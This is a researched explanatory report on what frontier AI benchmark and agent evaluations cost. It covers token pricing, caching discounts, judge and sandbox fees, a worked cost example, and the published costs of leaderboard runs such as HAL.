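# The Cost of Running Frontier AI Evaluations, and How It Shapes Which Ones Get Run

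## What an evaluation run consists of and what has to be paid for

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The evaluator gives each task to the model, collects the output and grades it. With a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, running the tasks and grading the outputs usually both cost money. The model's provider charges for the text the model reads and writes, and the evaluator often pays for a second model to do the grading. Running one model through one benchmark once can cost from under a dollar to nearly $11,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face.

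Several kinds of organisation run these tests. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate their own models during development and before release. Commercial testers such as Artificial Analysis run many companies' models on the same benchmarks and publish the comparison. University groups design benchmarks and keep public leaderboards. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute test models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their safeguards. Nonprofits such as METR and Epoch AI evaluate AI companies' models from the outside.

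### One task from start to finish

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 everyday requests to a personal assistant. One task, which the paper describes in detail, is to choose a restaurant. The assistant must pick one dinner spot for someone named Zainab that evening and write a short note that rules out the near-misses and names the files behind the budget and timing decisions. It works from a workspace of 180 files, including emails, calendar entries, receipts and saved web pages. Some of the files conflict. For example, a saved listing shows one bistro as open that night, but an email confirms that it is booked for a private event.

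A language model only takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software to open those files. That software is the harness, also called a scaffold. The harness sends the model the prompt and a description of the available tools, such as a terminal. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps a command to list the inbox. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. Each such exchange is a turn, and a model that works through a task in many turns is an agent. (The glossary in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, records every step and adds up the grades.)

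The turns continue until the model gives a final answer or the harness ends the attempt. Caps on turns and time are budget limits. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of professionals' questions about spreadsheets, allows each agent 200 turns and 60 minutes.

The dinner task should end with a note in an output folder. Code can grade some kinds of output cheaply, and ten of the ShellBench tasks have their own code tests, but free-form notes are harder to check that way. For the other 90 tasks, Koc and colleagues use a judge, or grader, which is a language model that grades another model's output. The judge works from a rubric, a list of separate criteria. The dinner task has nine. The judge can inspect the files the agent left behind, and it grades one criterion per turn, so grading is itself a small agent run with its own token costs.

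The note passes only if it meets all nine criteria. Of 846 attempts at this task, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed. In 518 attempts, the note failed only because it did not name the required files.

An attempt, or rollout, is one try by a model at one task. The 846 attempts came from 94 pairings of a model with a harness, each tried three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort (a setting that controls how many tokens a model spends thinking). Evaluators run the second and third attempts, called repeats, because the same model under the same settings can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Across all of ShellBench, 42.9% of single attempts passed, but all three attempts passed in only 26.5% of the groups of three. An evaluation run is all the attempts by one model in one harness at one level of reasoning effort. Its score is usually the share of attempts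 that passed.

### The items on the bill

Providers charge by the token, the unit of text that models read and write. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Providers list prices in dollars per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output.

The tested model's tokens are often the largest item, and for agents most of them are input. The reason lies in the turn structure. Every model call receives the conversation so far, as *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on the token costs of coding agents, explains, so the model processes the early files and tool results again and again. Suppose the opening prompt takes P tokens and each turn adds d more. Over n turns the model then reads

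nP + d × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. With a prompt of 5,000 tokens and 2,000 added per turn, an attempt of 30 turns reads about 1.0 million tokens and one of 60 turns about 3.8 million. Twice the turns means nearly four times the input. Providers give a discount on text that they have recently processed for the same customer (caching), which lowers the price of the re-reading but not the number of tokens.

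In ShellBench, the average token cost per attempt ranged from $0.014 for OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna to $1.10 for GPT-6 Astra. The cost also depended on the harness, with Astra costing an estimated $0.60 per attempt in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw. All these estimates exclude grading, infrastructure and some retries, so the full cost is considerably higher.

The next expense is the judge's tokens, which can cost more than everything else. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models clarify a scientific computing problem in conversation, each case needed three judge calls. Judging cost about $151, compared with about $120 for the tested models. The $120 excludes one open-weight model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, so the comparison somewhat overstates the judge's relative cost. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of privacy in systems with several users, judging took about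 5.6 times as many calls as running the agents, but the judges were cheap models and did not account for most of the $1,549 bill.

Some benchmarks need still more models. A test of a customer-service agent needs a customer, for instance, and a second language model usually plays that part. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve the same user over a long period, has an unusually complete account of where the money went:

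| Item | Input tokens (millions) | At list price | With caching discounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building the benchmark | 29 | $138 | $138 |
| Tested agents | 2,208 | $3,114 | $1,394 |
| Supporting model roles | 299 | $298 | $196 |
| Total | 2,536 | $3,550 | $1,728 |

Agents that run commands also need a machine to run them on. This is normally a sandbox, an isolated computer that the evaluator can reset after each attempt. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents that operate a desktop, rents two sandboxes per attempt from the cloud company Modal, one for the agent and one for the desktop. Grading can also use paid tools. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, an outside service called Reducto extracts the contents of files for the judge to read.

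When the task is to train or serve a model, the evaluator has to supply graphics processors (GPUs). OpenAI's MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on one GPU for each of 75 machine-learning competitions, or 1,800 GPU-hours for one pass. The Hugging Face article puts the GPU cost at $2,700 and the total, including tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview model, at roughly $5,500. GPUs can be a smaller share of the total. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents work to speed up a model server. A full evaluation of 12 two-hour runs costs between about $70 and $1,650, of which GPUs account for $47.76. Nearly all of the variation comes from the price of the tested model.

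Staff time also has to be paid for. Professionals in 13 fields wrote the *GDP.xlsx* tasks, and every task went through three rounds of review. Four people besides the author reviewed each ShellBench task, and annotators later graded 290 sampled decisions by hand to check the judge. For RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering, human experts made 71 attempts to provide a baseline for the agents. Dollar figures are much harder to find for any of this work than for tokens. Models can do part of it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of having a model look for faulty tasks in a 500-task benchmark at $200 to $400.

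### Adding it up

The total has a simple form:

total = attempts × (inference cost + grading cost) + fixed costs

Inference cost is the cost of running one attempt. Most of it goes to the tested model's tokens, but it also includes sandboxes, GPUs and supporting models, because their cost grows with the number of attempts. The evaluator pays fixed costs, such as the cost of writing and reviewing the tasks, only once, however many models it tests.

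The number of attempts grows quickly because it is the number of tasks multiplied by the numbers of repeats, models, harnesses and settings. *APEX-Agents* ran 8 agents on 480 tasks with 8 attempts at each, which makes 30,720 attempts. ShellBench has 100 tasks, 94 pairings, three effort levels and three attempts at each task, which makes 84,600. A single ShellBench run, with one pairing at one effort level, is 300 attempts. At the average costs above, a run of GPT-6 Astra costs about $180 in Pi and $580 in OpenClaw, before grading.

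The formula needs average costs, which a handful of trial attempts may not estimate well. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. On the same problem, a model's most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another. Attempts that don't count towards a score also use tokens, such as those that Garre and colleagues exclude from their pass rates for hitting the 60-minute limit.

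Published totals normally cover only the final runs, but a team improving an agent reruns the benchmark after each change to the prompt, the harness or the model. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass of an expensive model over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software problems that involve images, costs more than $2,200. A development cycle can include dozens of passes.

Evaluators also don't always pay list prices. Amazon Web Services sponsored the computing for the ShellBench analysis, and in the older work described next, the model providers supplied free credits.

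### How the bill grew

Costs from 2022 are out of date but still a useful baseline. That year, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) put 30 models through 42 kinds of test at Stanford University. For models reached through a provider's paid interface (API), the fees ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model. The $85 was for a code model that answered only about a tenth as many queries as the others, and the cheapest general text model cost $168 to test. The API fees totaled $38,001, and the open models also required about 19,500 GPU-hours.

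HELM was expensive because it had about 17.4 million questions, though each was short, at roughly 700 tokens including the answer. Two developments have since raised the cost of a single attempt.

One source of cost is long reasoning. Starting in late 2024, developers released models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and the evaluator pays for those tokens as output. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in early 2025 Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 to test 12 reasoning models, or over $430 each, and about $2,400 to test more than 80 others, or less than $30 each. On the same seven benchmarks, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 produced 44 million tokens and cost $2,767, while its GPT-4o produced 5.5 million and cost $109. o1 cost 25 times as much because it produced eight times as many tokens and its prices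 were about three times as high.

The same two factors, token use and price, explain the cost difference between two Google models in The Decoder's *Gemini Flash 2.5 becomes 150 times more expensive for reasoning tasks*. The newer model used 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor, at almost nine times the output price, so it cost about 150 times as much. Token use can also rise sharply within a single model. In the benchmark runs behind Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking switched on.

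The other development is the move from single questions to agents. Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a one-step coding problem, and about 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. If each turn adds a similar amount of text, input grows quadratically, as in the formula above, although Bai and colleagues call the growth exponential. Quadratic growth is enough to explain token counts this large. On MLE-bench, o1-preview used about 1.7 million input tokens per competition, compared with 700 tokens for a HELM query.

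*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of benchmark costs over time, found that larger models and longer reasoning had offset, and in some cases more than offset, the steep fall in the price of tokens of a given quality over the same years. Artificial Analysis's own costs fit that finding. Its full set of tests cost $2,767 for o1 and over $4,000 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the latter figure coming from *State of the AI Model Landscape*, Conffab's summary of a talk from the company, although the set changed in between. University projects now face similar bills per model for testing agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for example, spent roughly $40,000 on 9 models and 9 benchmarks. In a 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI suggested that thorough and timely evaluation of new reasoning models might cost millions of dollars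 a year.

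## Estimating inference cost from a price list

Providers report the number of tokens behind every response, so an evaluator with a price list can work out what an attempt cost, or estimate the cost in advance. Most lists have four token prices. Uncached input is text that the model processes from scratch. A cache write stores the processed form of a prompt's opening part at the provider for a limited time, usually at a small premium over ordinary input. A cache read reuses the stored part when a later request begins with exactly the same text, at a steep discount. Output is everything the model generates, including reasoning that the customer never sees. With prices in dollars per million tokens, an attempt costs

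(uncached input × input price + cache writes × write price + cache reads × read price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000 + tool and container fees

*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) estimates its costs from list prices checked on stated days in October 2026, and leaves out containers and GPUs. The arithmetic is reliable if the token counts are right. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) priced 360 calls to OpenAI and Anthropic models from the providers' usage reports, and the totals matched the change in the account balances to the cent.

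The prices below are in dollars per million tokens and come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's price list and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The prices for GPT-6 Luna come from an OpenAI list published two weeks before the one used for the other OpenAI models.

| Model | Input | Output | Cache write | Cache read | Date read (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
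| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | 1 December |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $10.00 | $0.40 | 21 November |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $15.00 | $3.75 from 12 January 2027 | $0.15 | 30 November |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.125 | $0.01 | 6 November |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.125 | $0.01 | 1 December |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.625 | $0.05 | 1 December |

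The cache-write prices in the table cover five minutes of storage at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache at twice the input price, and OpenAI sells a 12-hour cache at 2.5 times the input price. For some models, Google also charges for storing cached text. The rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is $0.50 per million tokens per hour until the end of 2026.

Output costs five times as much as input for every model in the table. The discount on cache reads varies, and for agents it can matter more than the input and output prices. A cache read costs a tenth of the input price on GPT-6 Luna, a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra and a fortieth on Fable 5.2.

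### A worked example

By the formula given earlier, an agent whose prompt starts at P tokens and grows by a tokens per turn reads, over T turns,

TP + aT(T − 1)/2

input tokens.

An attempt of 50 turns might start with a prompt of 10,000 tokens that grows by 2,000 per turn, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,500. Summed over all 50 prompts, the input is 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.95 million tokens, although the longest prompt has only 108,000. The output is 25,000 tokens.

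Now suppose the cache works perfectly. The provider stores each piece of text the first time it arrives, which makes 10,000 + 49 × 2,000 = 108,000 tokens of cache writes. The other 2.842 million input tokens are repeats, which the provider charges as cache reads. It bills the model's output first at the output price and then as new input on the following turn.

| | Tokens | Fable 5.2, no caching | Fable 5.2, cached | Fable 5, cached |
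| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New input | 108,000 | $0.86 | $1.08 | $1.35 |
| Repeated input | 2,842,000 | $22.74 | $0.57 | $2.84 |
| Output | 25,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.25 |
| One attempt | | $24.60 | $2.65 | $5.44 |
| 100 tasks, 3 repeats | | $7,380 | $795 | $1,633 |

So caching cuts the bill by 89%, and a team that budgets from the input and output prices alone would overestimate the cost about ninefold. The same cached attempt costs $3.22 on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 5 cents on GPT-6 Luna. On Gemini 4 Neon it costs about $1.13, if Google bills new text as ordinary input until the write charge begins in January. These figures assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, but the counts always differ at least slightly.

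The last column shows the effect of a cut in the cache price. Fable 5 costs $10 for input, $50 for output, $12.50 for cache writes and $1 for cache reads. Its successor, Fable 5.1, kept the first three prices and lowered cache reads to $0.25. That change alone reduces the example's cost from $5.44 to $3.31, and someone comparing only input and output prices would miss it. Fable 5.2 then cut all four prices by a fifth, which reduces the example's cost to $2.65. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the new prices as $8 for input and $40 for output.

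The cut also changes which item costs the most. Bai and colleagues broke down the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on coding tasks and found that cache reads cost more than any other kind of token at every stage. In the example, cache reads make up 52% of the cost at Fable 5's prices but only 21% at Fable 5.2's, where text new to the conversation accounts for the rest.

### Discounts and surcharges

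Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer batch processing at half price. The customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. This suits a benchmark of single questions, because no question depends on the answer to another. But the harness can't send an agent's second request until it has run the tool call from the first. In *Need more completion_window options for batching, like 12h or multiple days*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that 24 hours was the only completion window. If every turn took that long, the example attempt would last 50 days. Anthropic's hosted service for running agents has no batch mode.

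When turns are slow, the cache also expires between them, and on a long attempt caching saves more than the batch discount does. The example costs $12.30 at Fable 5.2's batch prices without any cache reads, compared with $2.65 at standard prices with caching.

OpenAI offers two compromises between price and speed. Its flex mode charges half price for individual requests in exchange for slower answers, and an agent can use it turn by turn. If OpenAI lacks the capacity to serve a flex request, it refuses the request and, according to its *Flex processing* guide, doesn't charge for it. But OpenAI is winding flex down and hasn't extended it to GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer option is a discount on background requests, which OpenAI runs asynchronously while the customer's software checks back for the result. For GPT-6.2 Astra and three cheaper models, eligible background requests cost 30% less with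 a two-hour completion window and 40% less with an eight-hour one.

The background discount is smaller for agents than it looks. A turn that takes more than 30 minutes outlasts OpenAI's cheaper cache, so a cautious evaluator would pay for 12-hour cache writes, at twice the price. With those writes and no cache misses, the example costs $3.01 in the two-hour window and $2.58 in the eight-hour window, compared with $3.22 at standard rates. If every turn took the full window, 50 turns would take 100 hours in the two-hour window and 400 in the eight-hour window, though an evaluator can run many attempts in parallel.

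Fast modes cost more than standard service. Anthropic charges double ($16 and $80) for Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed, and OpenAI also charges double for fast mode. OpenAI's ultrafast mode costs three times the standard rate for GPT-6.2 Astra until the end of February 2027 and six times from March. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, cached input keeps its discount in fast mode, but a fast request can fall back to standard service. The response records which service handled the request, so an evaluator can check before applying a price.

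Long prompts can trigger a surcharge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page sets the threshold at 272,000 input tokens. Above it, OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices and multiplies the output price by 1.5 for every token in the request. OpenAI's September price list had separate columns for these rates, but its November list has one rate per model, so evaluators have to check the model's own page. The surcharge may affect few requests. In *Science Prediction Universe*, 26 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 22,608 requests exceeded the threshold. An attempt that grows like the example would cross it on turn 133.

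Anthropic charges a flat rate for most of its recent models, up to a million tokens. The exception is Haiku 5.5, whose prices rise fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens. In the example, only the last four of the 50 turns exceed that length, but the higher prices on those turns raise the cost of a cached attempt from 5.4 cents to 7.9 cents. Long conversations are expensive even at a flat rate. Epoch AI calculated that one request to Claude Opus 5 with 100,000 tokens of cached context, 1,000 new tokens and 1,000 tokens of output costs about 8 cents. It also calculated that 900,000 tokens of cached context would cost 45 cents alone. Some harnesses therefore summarise the conversation when it gets long. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does so by default before the conversation reaches 272,000 tokens.

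All three companies charge about 10% more when a customer needs data processed in a particular region. This can apply to government testers or to evaluations with confidential material.

Tools add separate fees. Web search costs $10 per 1,000 searches at Anthropic and OpenAI, which generally also charge for the search results as input tokens. Google charges $14 per 1,000 after 5,000 free searches a month but doesn't charge for the tokens. If each of 300 attempts made 20 searches, the search fees would be $60 at Anthropic and $14 at Google, assuming none of that month's free searches had been used. The results then stay in the conversation, and processing them again adds to the cost of every later turn.

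OpenAI charges from $0.03 to $1.92 per 20 minutes for a sandbox container, depending on memory. A 4 GB container costs $0.36 an hour, so 300 hour-long attempts would cost $108. Anthropic gives each organisation 1,550 free container hours a month and charges $0.05 an hour after that. The descriptions of Anthropic's computer-use tools also add about 4,500 tokens to every request. Over 50 turns at Fable 5.2's prices, those tokens would cost $1.80 without caching and $0.09 with it.

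Finally, some prices are temporary. Until 30 November 2026, Google refunded half of what customers spent on Gemini 4 Argon, which reduced its price from $4 and $20 to $2 and $10. The introductory prices of Gemini 3.8 Flash will also double after 31 December. Repeating a run after such a date can cost twice as much for the same token counts, so a published cost needs to include the date of its prices as well as the model.

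### Where estimates go wrong

The prices are public, so most of the uncertainty is in the token counts. Even for a fixed text, the count varies between model families, because each has its own tokenizer for splitting text into tokens. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on routing requests to the cheapest suitable model, found that Qwen-3.5-9B's tokenizer turned the same prompts into about twice as many input tokens as the GPT models' tokenizers did.

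A tokenizer can also change between versions of a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it told customers to expect between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, measured 1.46 times as many on one long system prompt. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, based on traffic through its own service, puts the increase at 32–45% and notes that caching offset most of it. A budget based on the older model's token counts would have been too low even at the same price per token.

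Output length is harder to predict, because reasoning models generate a variable amount of hidden text before they answer. If the model in the worked example generated another 1,500 thinking tokens per turn, the cost of a cached attempt would rise from $2.65 to $5.65, even if none of them stayed in the conversation. Moon ran Claude Fable 5 once on each of 30 competition mathematics problems. The median call cost $0.10, the mean was $0.22, and the most expensive call cost $1.99, nearly a third of the total. When Willison asked Fable 5.2 for a drawing at its maximum reasoning effort, it used 128,000 tokens on thinking and ran out before producing an image. Those tokens cost $5.12 at list price.

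Token use varies so much between models that list prices are a poor guide even to which of two models will be cheaper. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run, by a factor of up to 28. A later version covers 336 comparisons and, according to Moon, puts the share at roughly one in three.

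The worked example also assumed a perfect cache. If the provider instead finds only 90% of the repeated text in its cache and charges the rest as new cache writes, the attempt costs $5.43, about double. The estimate is so sensitive because a token that misses the cache on Fable 5.2 costs 50 times as much as one that hits it. A single complete miss on the last turn, which can happen if a tool takes longer than five minutes and the cache expires, adds $1.04. The one-hour cache adds $0.65 to the attempt, so it's worth buying if even one such late miss is likely.

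Harness design affects the hit rate too. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as web research agents, with 40 sessions per model under each caching arrangement. Its no-caching baseline put a unique identifier at the start of the prompt. The provider reuses only text that matches from the first character onwards, so nothing after the identifier could be cached. A harness that opens its prompt with the current time accidentally prevents caching in the same way, and one that changes the list of tools partway through an attempt can too.

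Caching saved between 41% and 80% in those tests, depending on the model, less than the 89% in the example. The researchers primed the cache beforehand and recorded that cost separately, so the saving in normal use would be slightly smaller. They found that caching only the fixed 10,000-token system prompt saved about as much as caching the whole conversation. That shouldn't hold for longer attempts, where the history is much longer than the system prompt. In the 50-turn example, the bill would be $20.80 with only the first 10,000 tokens cached.

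Artificial Analysis publishes the cost of running its own set of benchmarks, so it has to assume a cache hit rate. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the method, which starts with the token counts that each provider reports during the evaluation, including cached input, reasoning and output. In the rare cases where a provider reports none, Artificial Analysis counts the tokens with a standard tokenizer. It then combines the counts with the model's typical hit rate, measured live, because the rate in the single evaluation run may have been unusual. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the company measures the typical rate every six hours by running agents through multi-turn tasks drawn from its coding, knowledge-work and automation evaluations, and recording the share of cacheable input that the provider reports as read from the cache.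 It then prices input, cache hits, cache writes, reasoning and answers separately.

The result estimates what a typical customer would pay, which can differ from what Artificial Analysis paid but is probably more useful for comparing models. The estimate assumes that a hit rate from a mixture of tasks applies to each benchmark, but a benchmark with slow tools or very short conversations could have a lower rate. Typical rates can be high. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* page shows a 96% hit rate for requests through the company's gateway.

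Simple accounting mistakes can cause larger errors than any of this. For OpenAI's models, the input token count includes cached tokens, so *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of models that read legal documents, subtracts them before applying the full price. Anthropic reports cached tokens separately. Its sample usage report lists 105 input tokens and 7,123 cache-read tokens, so the first number can't include the second. An evaluator who forgot to subtract the cached tokens would estimate the cost of the cached GPT-6.2 Astra attempt at more than $25 instead of $3.22.

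Output is also easy to undercount. The usage table in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark of research-level physics problems, counts output and reasoning tokens for models with tools only in the final turn. Text from earlier turns is counted as input. Costs estimated from these counts are too low because output tokens cost more than input tokens.

Retries add tokens that may not appear in the results. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, though many failures are free. Google, for example, generally charges only for requests that succeed, but since 13 November 2026 it has also charged for Gemini 4 responses that pass 32,000 tokens before timing out. Failures on the evaluator's side cost more. If the harness crashes on turn 49, the provider still charges for those 49 turns, and the evaluator has to pay for them again on the retry.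 *DuoCook* (2026), a benchmark in which models plan and coordinate in a cooking game, counts the tokens of all calls, including retries.

The invoice can differ from the list-price estimate even when the token counts are right. *DuoCook* reached one of its models through OpenRouter, which may send a request to a more expensive provider than the one whose price the evaluator looked up. The list-price estimate for that model was too low, so the paper uses the change in the account balance instead. More often the invoice is lower than the estimate, because large customers negotiate discounts, cloud companies reduce prices in return for committed spending, and some evaluators have free credits. The list-price figure is still the better one to publish, because it shows other groups what they would have to pay to repeat the work.

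### Running a small pilot first

Most of the uncertainty is in the token counts, so the best way to reduce it is to measure them on a small sample. Models are poor at forecasting their own token use. When Bai and colleagues had coding agents inspect a task and predict how many tokens they would use, the predictions were systematically too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best). For two older Claude models, making the prediction cost more than twice as much as doing the task. Expert estimates of difficulty aren't much better. Some tasks that experts thought would take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

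A pilot should use the same harness, reasoning effort and budget limits as the full run, and log all four token counts for every request. The tasks should be a random sample. Starting with the easy ones gives a low estimate, because models generally use more tokens on problems they fail to solve. Different tasks are usually more informative than repeats of the same task, but a few repeats help show how much token use varies by chance. *TokenCast* (2026), a study of forecasting token use while an agent is running, repeated 48 tasks at least eight times each with GPT-5.4 and found a wide spread on all four of its benchmarks.

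The expected total cost is the mean cost per attempt times the number of attempts. The median doesn't reflect the rare, expensive attempts that make up much of the bill. In Moon's test of Fable 5, a budget based on the median would have covered less than half of the actual cost. A mean from a small sample is uncertain, though. Moon's 95% interval, from 30 calls, ran from about half the measured mean to 1.7 times it.

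In the worked example, 30 pilot attempts at $2.65 each would cost about $80, a tenth of the planned $795. If the uncertainty were similar to Moon's, the full run could cost between about $410 and $1,350. An evaluator who can't afford the upper figure should cut tasks or repeats, or set a spending cap, before the run starts. Comparing the pilot's total with the provider's invoice would also expose cached tokens counted twice or a missing fee while the sums are still small. If the turn limit changes after the pilot, the evaluator should recalculate the estimate with the formula for input tokens. Estimating the judge's tokens requires a separate pilot on outputs from the same attempts.

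## What published evaluation runs have cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University, has published the most detailed accounts of what agent evaluations cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes running 9 models on 9 benchmarks. This took 21,730 attempts and cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 per attempt.

The benchmarks cover web browsing, scientific programming, software engineering and customer service. The models range from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, at $15 and $75. For most benchmarks, the team used a harness that other researchers had built for that kind of task, but it also wrote a general-purpose harness and tried it on three. HAL's software can start hundreds of attempts at once on separate machines.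 It records every model call and calculates the cost of the tokens from a price list dated 24 September 2025.

OpenAI supplied free credits, so the team paid less than the total. The published costs for SWE-Agent, a harness for fixing software bugs, are too high because they include cached tokens at full price. About $1,000 went to runs with a customer-service harness, and the team discarded the results after finding that the harness's built-in examples came from the test set. The team ran most evaluations only once, because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model.

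The published analysis covers 142 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, out of 186 runs. The average run therefore cost roughly $215 to $280, depending on which runs the $40,000 includes. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a reproduction by Ndzomga with a similar average, $46,000 for 242 runs. Ndzomga also co-authored HAL, although the article calls the reproduction independent.

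### The spread within a benchmark

Averages don't reliably predict what a particular run will cost. The table's cost ranges are from the Hugging Face article, which took them from the leaderboard of Princeton University's *HAL* in April 2026. The best scores are from the live version of that leaderboard. Where two agents tie for the best score, the table lists the cheaper one.

| Benchmark | Task | Cheapest run | Most expensive run | Best score and its cost |
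| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis (102 tasks) | $0.19 | $77 | 33.3% for $12 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Airline customer service | $0.31 | $180 | 56.0% for $11 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming (338 sub-problems) | $0.12 | $625 | 9.2% for $2 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing the results of 45 papers | $2 | $510 | 77.8% for $87 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing 50 software problems | $4 | $1,600 | 72.0% for $464 |
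| Online Mind2Web | Using live websites (300 tasks) | $5 | $1,610 | 42.3% for $171 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web research | $7.80 | $2,829 | 74.5% for $178 |

On each of these benchmarks, the most expensive run cost at least 250 times as much as the cheapest, and on SciCode it cost over 5,000 times as much. The run with the best score always cost far less than the most expensive one.

The opening summary of the Hugging Face article gives $2,829 as what a GAIA run on a frontier model can cost, but that is the top of a range that starts at $7.80. The figure is also "before caching". In the tests of web research agents described earlier, caching saved between 41% and 80%. Savings of that size would bring the run down to between about $570 and $1,670.

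The run seems to be one of OpenAI's o3 at medium reasoning effort, which the article lists elsewhere at $2,828. o3 answered 28.5% of the questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released five months after o3, later scored 74.5% in the same general-purpose harness for $178, about a sixteenth of the cost.

o3's high cost on GAIA probably has more to do with how it behaved in that harness than with o3 being an expensive model. It may, for instance, have taken many turns without reaching an answer. At medium effort, o3 has the best score on ScienceAgentBench, for $12, and on AssistantBench, another set of web tasks, for $15.

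Online Mind2Web has a similar pair of runs. Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use harness scored 40.0% and cost $1,577, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness scored 42.3% and cost $171. Kapoor and colleagues use this ninefold difference in cost to illustrate how much the harness matters. But the runs also used different models, and Sonnet 4 had higher list prices than GPT-5, so the difference can't be attributed to the harness alone.

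Evaluations outside HAL can also be expensive. The OpenHands Index, another public leaderboard, records the cost of running recent models on five software benchmarks in a single harness. *EarlyEval* reports that one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $1,000 for two of the three frontier models it examined.

### Why the same tasks cost more for one agent than another

The simplest reason some models cost more to evaluate is their list price. Opus 4.1's input tokens cost 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash's, and its output tokens almost 190 times as much, so Opus would cost far more to run even if both models used the same number of tokens. Paying more per token sometimes improves the score very little. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5 scored 30%, while OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

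Measuring the effect of the harness requires keeping the model the same. ShellBench ran GPT-6 Astra in both OpenClaw and Pi, and it cost about three times as much in OpenClaw. HAL has 24 comparisons in which the same model used both a specialised and a general-purpose harness. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of them, but the specialised harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini.

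The Exgentic project spent far more, $22,000, running agents in different configurations. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that the most expensive configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks, and treats this as evidence that the harness is a main driver of cost. But if the configurations used different models, some of that gap comes from differences in the models' list prices.

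A harness affects cost largely through the number of turns a task takes, but that number also varies by model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes turn counts for GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark of professional work. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol took 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. With the prompt from the earlier worked example, a model would read 0.79 million tokens over 24 turns and 4.14 million over 60. Astra's shorter attempts may have lowered the quality of its work, since it scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol on this benchmark but beat it on most of the others.

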